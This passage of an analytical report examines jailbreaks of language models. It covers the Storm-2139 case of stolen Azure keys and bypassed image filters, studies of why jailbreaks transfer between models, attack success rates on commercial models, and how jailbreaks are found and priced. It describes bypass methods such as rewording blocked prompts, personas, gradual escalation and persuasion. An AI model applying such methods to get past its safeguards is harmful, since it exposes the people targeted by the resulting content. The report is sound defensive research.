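Microsoft makes some of this a contractual duty. According to the complaint, its code of conduct requires customers who build on its generative AI to provide meaningful human oversight, look for fraudulent accounts, put strong technical limits on inputs and outputs, and test their applications thoroughly. Its guidance also advises them to avoid open-ended content generation. Narrow products have an advantage here because they can block whole subjects that a general assistant has to handle. A bank, for example, can block every request that isn't about banking, including harmless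 ones, and few customers will mind.

None of it removes the jailbreak. If the assistant can still write free text, an attacker may still get forbidden text out of it.

### Compared with ordinary security failures

Companies have long dealt with stolen passwords, badly configured servers and flaws in software they didn't write. A jailbreak resembles each of these in some way, and people who treat it as the wrong one blame or contact the wrong party.

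| Failure | Where the fault lies | Who is exposed | Who can repair it | Would a good internal audit have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen password | How one firm or its staff handle credentials | That firm and its customers | The firm, by cancelling the password | Often, by finding poor storage or a missing second login check |
| Misconfigured server | One firm's settings | That firm and its customers | The firm, by changing the settings | Usually |
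| Flaw in a shared software library | Code that someone else wrote | Every firm that runs the affected version | The library's maintainers write the fix and each firm installs it | Rarely before the flaw is public, but a list of installed software reveals it afterwards |
| Jailbreak of a hosted model | The model's parameters, often together with gaps in classifiers | Every product on the model, to different degrees | Mainly the developer | An audit could find one, but the firm couldn't repair the model |

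The UK institute's testers had broken every model they tried, so a bank that hired good testers to audit its assistant would probably learn that it can be jailbroken. The bank could add a filter, narrow the assistant's job or switch models, but it couldn't fix the underlying weakness in the model. An audit can usefully establish how much damage a jailbroken assistant could do, because that depends on the bank's own systems.

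A jailbreak most closely resembles a flaw in a shared software library. In December 2021, security researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of Java programs use to keep logs. An attacker could trigger it by getting a program to log specially written text, often by submitting it through an ordinary web form. Firms with excellent security were exposed because they had all built on the same component. Most of this is also true of jailbreaks, which an attacker can likewise enter through an ordinary text box.

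But programmers can find the faulty lines in a software library, replace them and show that the old attack no longer works, and any firm can check its version number to see whether it is affected. A jailbreak exploits a learned tendency that is spread across the model's parameters, so no one can point to the faulty lines. Retraining makes the bad answer less likely for the known prompt and possibly for similar ones. A deployer also can't tell from the version number how exposed it is, since the same model complied with anywhere from 22% to 80% of attacks depending on the system prompt.

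Fixes also reach users differently. The Log4j maintainers could publish a fix, but each firm had to find and update its own copies of the library, including some inside other suppliers' products. A developer that hosts its model can change the model or its classifiers centrally, which improves deployers' products without anyone installing anything. Downloaded models are more like Log4j, because the developer can publish a better version but can't make anyone use it.

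The damage also tends to differ. The Log4j flaw could give an attacker control of the firm's server, while a jailbreak gives the attacker the model's output and access to whatever the deployer has connected to it. When nothing is connected, the likely victims are outsiders, such as the targets of malware written with the model, and the harm to the deployer is mostly reputational. This probably weakens the deployer's incentive to pay for prevention.

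### Storm-2139: stolen keys and bypassed filters

Attacks can combine a failure at one firm with a failure of the model's safeguards. The best-documented example is the subject of Microsoft's legal action against a group it calls Storm-2139, although most of the documents are Microsoft's own.

In late July 2024, Microsoft found that someone was using customers' API keys to make prohibited images on its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify the customer, so anyone who has the key can act as that customer. Microsoft cancelled the first stolen key it found, then saw more appear on an anonymous message board. In a May 2025 article, Microsoft attributed the thefts to customers who had left their keys exposed on a public platform. But in its complaint three months earlier, it had alleged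 systematic theft from several customers, including firms in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and admitted that it didn't know exactly how the defendants had obtained all of the keys.

The complaint describes two programs. One gave users a simple screen for requesting images from DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. The other was a relay that sent the requests to Azure with stolen keys and returned the images. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the network had creators who built the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and users who made the images. Many of the images were sexual pictures of celebrities who had not consented. An email to Microsoft's lawyers described one relay with more than 3,500 users, but several of the emails the lawyers received came from suspected members trying to blame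 one another.

A key alone was not enough to produce such images, because Azure's filters still checked each request. Microsoft alleges that the software tried to stop Azure from rewriting users' prompts into safer ones and told users when a filter had rejected a prompt. Users reworded blocked prompts, described celebrities instead of naming them, disguised forbidden words with unusual notation and shared what worked. DALL·E also had its own safeguards, since OpenAI had removed the most explicit images from its training data and filtered requests. Microsoft says users produced thousands of harmful images despite all these safeguards.

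The stolen keys gave the group free access under other people's names, and the bypasses let them make prohibited images. Three of the alleged users got into Azure with the stolen keys but did not appear to have made any prohibited images, which is consistent with theft without a jailbreak. A paying customer could have typed the same prompts without stealing a key, but Azure OpenAI was a restricted service with eligibility rules, and Microsoft could have traced the images to that customer and closed the account.

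The stolen keys and the bypassed filters also needed separate fixes. Cancelling a key stopped the misuse of one customer's account but didn't protect other customers who had left keys in public. Better security habits at those firms would have prevented much of the theft, and a routine search of their published code might well have found exposed keys. But the firms could not have repaired the filters themselves. Microsoft did that centrally, and reported that it had dealt with the bypass methods and strengthened its safeguards. It also helped the affected customers improve their security.

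However, much of what the group got around was Microsoft's own filtering, an outer layer that other sellers of the same model may not have, so it is a stretch to call the second half purely a failure of the model. Some of the relays also worked with other companies' AI services, and one version was for Google's cloud, so the group did not depend on a single provider.

Microsoft sued ten unnamed people on 19 December 2024 under laws on computer fraud, copyright, trademarks and racketeering, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the scheme. In February 2025, the company named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's later summary, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, says the seizure cut off the group's revenue but mentions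 no judgment, so the account of who did what still rests on allegations.

There were other businesses like Storm-2139. *From Models to Services* cites a study of 212 malicious services on underground markets. These services either used jailbreak prompts on public models or ran uncensored models directly.

### Correlated failure and central repair

If thousands of products share a weakness, they can fail at the same time. Economists and computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a region where every farm plants the same crop and one disease can destroy the whole harvest.

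Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, studied firms that all screen applicants with the same algorithm. They proved that overall decisions can get worse even when the shared algorithm is more accurate for each firm on its own, and even without a sudden shock. Their result concerns honest mistakes, whereas jailbreaks better fit the older worry about shocks. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) offers a measure that is easier to apply, which divides the rate at which all systems fail together by the rate expected if their failures were independent. If two products each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If they always fail together, the joint rate is 1% and the ratio is 100.

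If an insurer covers 1,000 firms against jailbreak losses, and each firm has a 1% chance per year of a £1 million claim, the expected cost is £10 million a year. If the firms' failures are independent, more than 20 claims in a year would happen less than once in 500 years, so £20 million would nearly always be enough. If a single jailbreak hits all the firms or none, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £1 billion in the other. Covering more firms that use the same model wouldn't diversify this risk.

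Financial supervisors have a similar concern. In *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators across countries, listed dependence on a small number of providers as one of the main AI-related vulnerabilities. Its concern is wider than jailbreaks, because a provider can also have an outage or withdraw a model, as when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users in June 2026.

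For jailbreaks, the all-or-nothing case is probably too pessimistic. An attacker who wants dangerous instructions needs them only once, so the harm does not grow in proportion to the number of vulnerable products, although having more of them lets the attacker pick the least protected one. Losses could multiply when products give the model tools, but an attacker would have to exploit each firm separately, and the firms have connected different tools to the model. The all-or-nothing case is strongest where many firms give the same model similar powers, as with coding agents, most of which can read files and run commands.

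Against the monoculture argument, shared hosting also lets one repair protect everyone. In over 99% of cases, Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique that Amazon had reported, and customers did not have to install it. If a thousand teams maintained separate models, each would have to notice the problem, and many of the teams would be small. The custom GPTs partly support this reply, since the old persona prompt failed on about 94% of the apps even though most of their creators had done little about security.

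A central repair protects only hosted copies, and the developer can make it only after someone reports the jailbreak. How much damage happens in the meantime depends on how long the repair takes. The repair's side effects also reach every product that uses the hosted model. Anthropic's new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so every Fable 5 customer who writes software got more false alarms along with the protection.

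A small firm is probably safer using a well-defended shared model than an obscure one it has to protect by itself. But an insurer or regulator responsible for thousands of such firms still has reason to worry if they all choose the same model. Using models from several developers would spread the risk, but only to the extent that a jailbreak for one fails on the others.

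## Why the same jailbreak often works on other developers' models

Researchers have known since 2023 that a jailbreak can carry over from one developer's model to another's. That year, Zou and colleagues wrote software to find strings of near-gibberish text that got an open-weight model to comply with a harmful request when added to it. They then tried the strings on closed models, whose parameters they couldn't see, and many of them worked. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports that strings developed on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, succeeded more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1 and more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) cites the same work for a smaller effect, in which a string developed on a Vicuna model raised a harmfulness score by about 24% across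 four closed models. The size of the effect evidently depends on the version of the attack and how researchers score it.

Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, found that gibberish jailbreak strings overfit the model they were developed on, which limits their success on other models. In a talk on transfer, Angell (2026) said that most current models recognize such strings and refuse. Some still transfer, and Robey, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) found statistical properties that correlate with transfer, such as how strongly a string pushes a model's internal state away from refusal. Jailbreaks in ordinary language transfer better, and most of the later evidence is about them.

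### Similar models share jailbreaks

Angell, Brinkmann and He tested jailbreak transfer among the 20 open-weight models mentioned earlier. They presented the results at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026 as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and an AI judge scored the roughly two million answers. As before, a prompt's strength on a model is its average score, and its success is its highest score.

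Twenty models make 380 pairs of a source and a target, counting each direction separately. To measure transfer for a pair, the researchers take the prompts whose strength on the source is above some threshold and average their success on the target. If four prompts pass the threshold and score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 on the target, transfer is 0.625. The requirement for the source is strict, but one harmful answer in ten is enough on the target. This fits an attacker's situation fairly well, since an attacker can ask again.

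To measure how similar two models are, they fed 10,000 harmless prompts to each model and recorded its internal representation of each one. For every prompt, they then listed the 100 other prompts whose representations were closest. The more the two models' lists overlap, the more similar the models are. The score for one prompt is the number of neighbours on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists share 60 neighbours, they contain 140 different prompts between them, and the score is 60/140, or about 0.43. Lists drawn at random would share about one neighbour and score about 0.005. Because the method compares lists of prompts rather than the representations directly, it works for models that differ in size and in how they split text into tokens.

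Angell described the correlation between model similarity and jailbreak transfer as loose, though it was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Jailbreaks always transferred strongly between very similar models, but they also did so between some dissimilar ones. Models from the same family tended to be more alike, probably because they share training data or because the developer trained one on another's output.

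Similarity between models seems to be enough for a jailbreak to transfer, but it isn't necessary. A strong enough jailbreak will break two models that have little in common, and two badly defended models will share many jailbreaks because almost anything works on both. Suppose models A and B each comply with half of all jailbreak prompts, chosen independently at random. About half of the prompts that break A will also break B, even though the models share no weakness. A transfer rate is therefore evidence of a shared flaw only if it is higher than the target model's usual rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts.

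Someone in the audience at Angell's talk objected to the similarity measure. A Llama model would represent harmless prompts in almost the same way just before and just after refusal training, but only the later version would refuse harmful requests. Angell accepted that one could build such a counterexample. All 20 models in the study had been through safety training, so its result is best read as a claim about models that already refuse most plain harmful requests.

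Transfer also depended on the kind of jailbreak. Prompts that use a persona transferred far more often than prompts that disguise the request with a cipher. According to the ICLR abstract, this is because natural language exploits representations that models share, while ciphers rely on quirks of one model. A more mundane reason, which Angell gave in the talk, is that a model that can't decode the request gives a useless answer, which the judge doesn't count as a success. Wei and colleagues saw the same pattern with encoded requests in 2023.

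### Whether similarity causes transfer

Correlation alone doesn't show that similarity between models causes jailbreaks to transfer, so the researchers increased similarity deliberately. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model on the other's answers to harmless requests. This made the models more similar, and jailbreaks that worked on the retrained model then worked more often on the model it had learned from. The increase was marginal for the pair with the smallest models and larger for the other two.

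One retrained model also became safer. A well-known persona jailbreak had an average strength of nearly 0.9 on Qwen2.5 7B but was weak on Llama 3.1 8B. After training on the Llama model's answers, the Qwen model began to refuse the persona too. Angell suggested that anything that makes two models more alike can transfer either a weakness or a defence. But the training data included some refusals, and the finding concerns a single jailbreak, so Angell treated it only as an interesting example. When asked, Angell said the evidence probably couldn't show whether the improvement came from training on the Llama model's answers in particular or from extra training of any kind.

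A preprint of the paper said that raising similarity "causally" increases transfer, while the ICLR abstract uses the weaker "systematically". But the title's claim became stronger, changing from *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* in 2025 to the conference version's claim that transfer "emerges from" shared representations. The evidence supports "predict" better than "emerges from". The experiment is decent evidence that copying another model's behaviour can increase transfer, but it used only three pairs of open models, so it can't establish that similar representations explain most of the transfer between commercial ones.

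### Why text carries over when internal changes do not

Gupta and colleagues asked which attacks should transfer at all. They distinguish attacks on the input, which change what goes into the model, from attacks on the representation, which change the numbers inside it. They claim that input attacks can transfer between models, but that representation attacks can do so only if the two models arrange their internal numbers in the same way.

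They prove this for two very simple networks. Network A turns an input *x* into a list of H numbers, φ(*x*), and outputs a weighted sum of them, *w*·φ(*x*). Network B holds the same information in different coordinates. Its list is Q⁻¹φ(*x*), where Q is an invertible matrix, and its weights are Qᵀ*w*. Because (Qᵀ*w*)·(Q⁻¹φ(*x*)) = *w*·φ(*x*), the two changes cancel, and both networks give the same output for every input.

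Any change to the input must then affect both networks identically, so an input attack transfers perfectly. Suppose an attacker instead adds a list of numbers δ directly to each network's internal representation. A's output changes by *w*·δ, while B's changes by (Qᵀ*w*)·δ = *w*·(Qδ), which is generally a different amount.

An attack that changes a model's internal numbers can fail on another model that produces the same output. Suppose model A stores (2, 3) and outputs the left number, while model B stores (3, 2) and outputs the right number. Both output 2. If an attacker adds 1 to the left number in each model, A's output changes to 3, but B now stores (4, 2) and still outputs 2.

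With more numbers, a partial effect is possible but normally tiny. Suppose Q is a random rotation, and the attacker has chosen the most damaging δ of a given size for A, which points in the same direction as *w*. Let R be the damage to B divided by the damage to A. It equals the cosine of the angle between *w* and Q*w*. R averages zero, since the attack is as likely to push B the wrong way as the right way. Its typical size, ignoring the sign, is

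average of |R| ≈ √(2/(πH)).

This comes to about 0.012 for H = 4,096, a common size for a small language model, so the attack typically keeps about 1% of its strength. The chance that it keeps at least a tenth is below three in a billion, according to a bound in the same paper.

Gupta and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real networks. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Altered images that fooled one classifier fooled the others about as often, or slightly less, but alterations to one classifier's internal numbers mostly failed to transfer. The main exception was the earliest layer, where the networks had perhaps not yet diverged much. The team found a similar pattern in language models. Optimised numbers fed directly into a model in place of words jailbroke that model but overwhelmingly failed on others with representations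 of the same size. Such attacks could transfer between models whose representations were closely aligned.

The proof assumes that two networks compute exactly the same function, which no two developers' models do. It therefore explains why a text jailbreak can transfer, but not how often one will. That depends on how similarly the models behave.

The argument is compatible with the work of Angell and colleagues, who attribute transfer to shared representations. Their similarity measure tests whether two models place the same prompts close together, which can happen even if the models store the information in completely different coordinates. For example, rotating a model's internal representations leaves all distances unchanged, so every prompt keeps the same nearest neighbours and the rotated copy would score a perfect 1. An attack designed for the original model's internal numbers would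 still mostly fail on the copy.

### Images

Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text. In 2024, two teams reported that image jailbreaks, pictures altered to make a model comply with a harmful request, did not transfer between these models. This was surprising because altered images had long transferred between image classifiers, and text jailbreaks had transferred between language models.

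*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, the ICLR 2026 version of Gupta and colleagues' paper, offers an explanation. Text enters every model through a tokeniser, as a sequence of discrete symbols. A picture enters through a projector, which converts it into internal numbers and differs from one model to the next. An altered picture therefore behaves more like a change to those numbers than like a change to the model's input. The abstract describes the tokeniser as shared, which is a little loose, since different model families take in the same text but split it differently.

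Text jailbreaks did transfer between vision-language models in the team's tests. The team developed each attack against two of 16 models and tried it on the other 14. A single attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, and it tended to be higher when the target used the same underlying language model as the source. Sharing the vision component made little or no difference.

But image jailbreaks can transfer too. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (ICLR 2026), Cui, Li and colleagues report strong transfer across models and harmful requests. They argue that earlier attempts failed because the altered images overfitted to the single model used to make them. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) reports that images developed with an open model got past the safeguards of Google's commercial model Gemini 3.1 Pro.

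These results show that image jailbreaks can transfer between models. They conflict less with Gupta and colleagues' account than they may appear to, because that account allows transfer when the models' internal geometry lines up, and the team itself produced image jailbreaks that transferred between models aligned in this way. Still, a picture is not exactly analogous to a change to a model's internal numbers, because it exists outside the model, and two models that both recognise a stop sign must respond to it in somewhat similar ways. A developer would therefore be unwise to rely on its projector being different from other developers' projectors.

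### Tests on commercial models

In 2026, several teams each developed jailbreaks on one open model and replayed them unchanged on commercial models. *JailBound* (2026) developed its attacks on Qwen2.5 14B, and *CoFiBreak* (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer.

| Test | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JailBound*, average of two request sets | 20.8% (Sonnet 4.5) | 29.5% (GPT-4.1) | 36.2% (2.5 Pro) |
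| *CoFiBreak*, one try | 13.2% (Opus 4.6) | 10.7% (GPT-5-mini) | 45.3% (3.1 Pro) |
| *CoFiBreak*, ten tries | 52.8% (Opus 4.6) | 35.2% (GPT-5-mini) | 89.9% (3.1 Pro) |

*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found a wider gap. Its 40 attacks had each received the top harm score on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. When the same attacks were replayed on other models, 28 scored at least 4 out of 5 on Gemini 3 Flash, compared with seven on Claude Opus 4.7 and six on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nine, three and two, respectively, received the top score. One limitation is that gpt-oss-120B, the model the attacks were developed on, was also the judge.

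These rates are for attacks that automated systems developed with a particular source model. The rows aren't comparable because each team chose its own requests and scoring. In both tests in the table, though, Gemini was the easiest of the three targets shown, and the low single-try rates on Claude and GPT models rose a lot with repeated tries. *JailBound* lists several possible reasons for weaker transfer to closed models, including filters around the model, its size and differences in safety training, but doesn't separate their effects.

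The widest comparison comes from an independent researcher who ran one reusable template on 23 models from seven companies. The template combined techniques that had all been public for years. In September 2025 it took two or three hours to get it working on a single model, and within about three days the researcher had confirmed that it worked on three of the four frontier models of the time, with no adjustment for each one. The later, larger test used 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks, and counted only answers that received a perfect harm score. Some of the results were:

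| Model | Reasoning off or minimal | Reasoning set high |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 97% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34% | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | 20% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |

Results cover the whole possible range, and much of the variation is between models from the same company. Anthropic's models ranged from complete failure to complete resistance. Opus and Sonnet blocked roughly half of the requests before the model produced any text, which suggests that classifiers helped. Haiku had no such blocking and still scored zero, so its safety training may have been sufficient alone. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick complied about 99% of the time, while the company's newer Muse Spark 1.1, with reasoning on, returned nothing for any of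 the 179 requests.

The models that scored zero may still be vulnerable to other jailbreaks, because their developers may have trained them against this template. The researcher had started reporting it to developers about a year before some of the tested models came out. Grok 4, for example, was among the most reliably jailbroken models in late 2025 but complied with only 11% of requests in the later run.

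The researcher also removed parts of the template one at a time on some of the older models. Removing one part cut the success rate by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five of the six parts mattered to at least one model. So a jailbreak can work on many models without exploiting the same weakness in each. If it combines several techniques, different models may be vulnerable to different ones, and a developer that trains its model against the technique that works on it won't protect its competitors' models.

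### Transfer is easier in one direction

Attacks that beat a well-defended model tend to work on more models than attacks that beat a weak one. The clearest measurements come from a public prompt injection competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus, but they worked 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models.

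This partly reflects how people attacked, since participants could adapt what worked on one model for another and may have needed better attacks to beat Opus. Jailbreaks also may not behave like prompt injections. But *SoK* (2026) compared jailbreaks and found a similar pattern. Prompts prepared on four models, including Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3, were tested on three smaller open models, and several attack methods succeeded more often on the target model than on the source. The survey suggests that this happens when the source is the more capable or cautious of the two. Even the best method had an average transfer rate of only about 43%.

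A free, weakly defended model is therefore a poor stand-in for the strongest commercial ones, though the replay tests show that it's far from useless to an attacker. A jailbreak that works on a leading model will probably work on many others, so a competitor's strong safeguards do little to protect a developer whose own are weak.

Sometimes attacks barely carry over to other models. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get AI agents to make unauthorized payments, and replayed every attack on 14 models. The results below are for 2,809 attacks at levels 2 to 4 of the test.

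| Models beaten | Single-message attacks | Multi-message attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 33 |
| 2 | 0 | 28 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |

No attack beat more than five of the 14. Attacks that got a model to request a forbidden payment carried over to other models much more readily than attacks that got the payment through, so part of the difference comes from how success is defined. At level 5, where the agent's own instructions told it to comply, 386 of 853 multi-message attacks beat at least one model and 13 of them beat 13 models each, but those results mostly reflect the effect of the instructions.

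*APort Vault* sensibly concludes that a firm that switches models to escape a known attack will probably escape that attack but gain no general protection. Spreading the insurer's 1,000 customers over several developers' models would reduce the chance that a single jailbreak hits them all. The reduction would be nearly total for attacks like those in the payment test, but rather small for a jailbreak good enough to beat the best-defended model.

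### What the models have in common

Developers train their models on similar text, use similar methods to teach refusal, and sometimes train on the output of other models. Any of these could make their models vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, but the strength of the evidence varies widely.

Training data is the only explanation that has had a large controlled test. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used small models that another project had trained on 25 collections of pre-training text, with three models per collection, each trained from a different random starting point. They made two versions of each model by giving it the same safety training with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The team then measured how closely the prompts that broke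 one model matched those that broke another, for every pair of models.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Prompts that reliably break one and also reliably break the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same pre-training run | 0.984 | 75% |
| The same text, but separate runs | 0.811 | 61% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 59% |

"Reliably" here means at least nine times in ten. Models from separate training runs on the same text differed from each other almost as much as models trained on different text. Even repeating a run from the same random starting point, on different hardware, produced models that matched the original at only about 0.84. So the choice of training text explains very little about which jailbreaks work on these models, although it explains about half of the variation in how often the models broke overall.

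However, the correlation between models that share neither text nor run is still high, at 0.779. Those models do have a design and safety training in common, and their collections of text may resemble one another. A good part of the correlation also comes from the prompts, because some templates are strong against every model and some requests are hard for any model to refuse. Where Chang and colleagues could estimate and remove these two effects, the difference between sharing a run and not sharing one grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Unrelated models are therefore similar largely in which templates are strong against them and which requests are easy to get answered, and much less similar in which template works with which request.

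Even the ranking of templates often changes between models. When two models came from separate training runs on the same text, the same one of 91 templates was best on both only 27% of the time, compared with 67% for two models from the same run. Someone moving to another company's model would do better with a few strong templates than with only the best one.

The 0.984 figure also supports the argument about products that share a model. If two firms train the same base model further without changing it much, their models may share most of its jailbreaks. *One Leak Away* (2025) found something similar in models fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B Chat. It used the original model's internal representations to predict, with about 75% accuracy or better, whether a jailbreak would carry over to an unseen fine-tuned version.

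Chang and colleagues tested only small models, with at most 1 billion parameters. Their automatic judge also missed many refusals, and a human check reduced the average compliance rate from 53% to 28%. Human labels on four of the models still showed a difference between shared and separate runs. It is unknown whether the pattern holds for frontier models, because nobody is likely to train one several times to test this.

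The evidence about similar safety methods is mostly indirect. The competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described should exist in every developer's models, which fits the success of persona prompts across model families but doesn't test the explanation. Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data for three base models and found nearly the same difference between shared and separate runs, 0.178 against 0.175. But both models in each comparison had the same kind of safety data, so this can't show whether models with different safety training share fewer jailbreaks. The 23-model test shows that the quality of safeguards greatly affects whether a given jailbreak works. An experiment that varied only the safety method would be needed to find out how much of the remaining overlap comes from developers using the same one.

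Training on other models' outputs is the explanation with the most direct experimental support, from the three pairs of models that Angell and colleagues made more alike. Anthropic considers the copying of its models' abilities enough of a threat to run classifiers against it, and a copy could inherit weaknesses along with skills. But developers rarely say what their training data contains, so outsiders can't tell how much of the transfer between commercial models comes from this kind of training.

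## How jailbreaks are found, shared and reused

Hobbyists find many jailbreaks by trying things on a chatbot until something works. Developers also pay people to look for them, some software searches for them automatically, and some users find them by accident.

### Routes to discovery

A hobbyist needs only an account and some patience, because the model's answer shows within seconds whether an idea worked. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) describes users posting early findings on Reddit and refining them together on the chat platform Discord. Their motives vary, and breaking a chatbot's rules can be legal. According to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, this is one reason the criminals among them are hard to track.

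Paid testers include contractors, government teams such as the UK AI Security Institute, and people who enter bounty programmes, in which a developer pays outsiders for the flaws they report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants must sign secrecy agreements, and many jailbreakers publish on X instead. Professionals also attack the best-protected subjects, where a single jailbreak can take hours of expert work, as Davies reported. The public therefore sees much of what hobbyists find but little of the professionals' work.

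Attackers can run an automated search on an open-weight model, where nobody limits the number of tries or watches the logs, and then replay the results on a commercial model. *JailBound* and *CoFiBreak* both worked this way. Gasmi and colleagues point out that automated searches often end up with variations of a few ideas. Software can also start from published techniques and combine them, which is how the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks in July 2026.

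Jailbreaks found by accident are the hardest to count. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examined 2.2 million real conversations and counted any that produced harmful text as a jailbreak, whatever the user had intended. It found 36,288, or about 1.6%. Some of those users presumably weren't trying to bypass the model's safeguards, but the data can't show how many.

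### How much skill it takes

Cisco, which makes network equipment and security products, tested 15 closed models from five companies in the first half of 2026. It used single prompts and also conversations in which the attacker could adapt to the model's answers. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, argue from the results that single-prompt tests alone may be a poor basis for safety decisions. Cisco's success rates for some of the models were:

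| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Five Claude models | 2% to 4% | 11% to 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

The conversations used five general approaches, including adopting a persona, rewording a refused request and escalating gradually. None of these requires programming. A conversation also gives an attacker several chances, so extra tries probably account for some of the increase. Nova 2 Lite's result is hard to explain this way, since it held up much better in conversations than against single prompts. The conversation figures are less precise because Cisco ran 2,006 single prompts on each model but an average of only about 97 conversations per model.

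These rates are weak evidence about weapons-related content, because the content that most often got through in the single-prompt tests was hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. Cisco also sells a product for protecting AI systems, so it has an interest in concluding that no model is safe by itself.

In a later test, Cisco's researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns and obtained information about biological weapons by steering the conversation gradually, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026), which relays a July *Wall Street Journal* report. The article's headline gives a success rate of 88%, but that number appears to come from the earlier test, where Grok 4.1 Fast failed 88.3% of the time with its reasoning switched off and 43.5% with it on. The 88.3% figure covers many kinds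 of harmful request, and Grok isn't one of the three chatbots in the July account.

Five turns is a short conversation, but the security researchers who held it knew what to try. The test is better evidence of how little effort a bypass takes than of how dangerous the results were, because "information about biological weapons" could mean anything from textbook facts to practical help.

Research from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School suggests that ordinary social skills can be enough to jailbreak a model. Lennart Meincke and colleagues, including Robert Cialdini, a psychologist known for his work on influence, tested whether persuasion makes models comply with objectionable requests. Their study, published in *PNAS*, covered models from three leading companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. In Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards*, Meincke said that people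 can get past protections "with basic persuasion techniques". Gasmi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after rewriting jailbreaks from online communities in 71 ways. Psychological rewrites, such as appeals to authority or urgency, worked significantly better than technical ones, such as encoding the text.

FAR.AI measured how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak by estimating how much money it would cost an attacker. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, built a toolkit that recombined the parts automatically, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four frontier models. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one subject, such as cyberattacks, which is narrower than the term's usual meaning. Their cost estimate assumes the attacker has the same toolkit.

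*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports hundreds of reliable jailbreaks across the two weaker models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each of which cost under $300 to break. Finding a jailbreak for Grok that worked in every subject cost $58, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Some of these jailbreaks were built from parts that a person could find in public forums and code repositories in about fifteen minutes. The team found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

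An ordinary attacker would also have to build the toolkit or get it from someone else, and the prices leave out that work. But the headline figures may understate how vulnerable the models are, because they assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held some attacks back. The good result for GPT-5.6 Sol has limits too, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, report that a universal jailbreak has since got that model to help with cyberattacks.

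Creo and colleagues compared jailbreak attempts typed by real users with normal chats, using measures such as vocabulary, predictability and readability. The difference was negligible in 33 of 36 comparisons and small in the other three. For example, messages in successful jailbreaks were slightly longer. They conclude that everyday users' jailbreak attempts don't get much more sophisticated than ordinary conversation.

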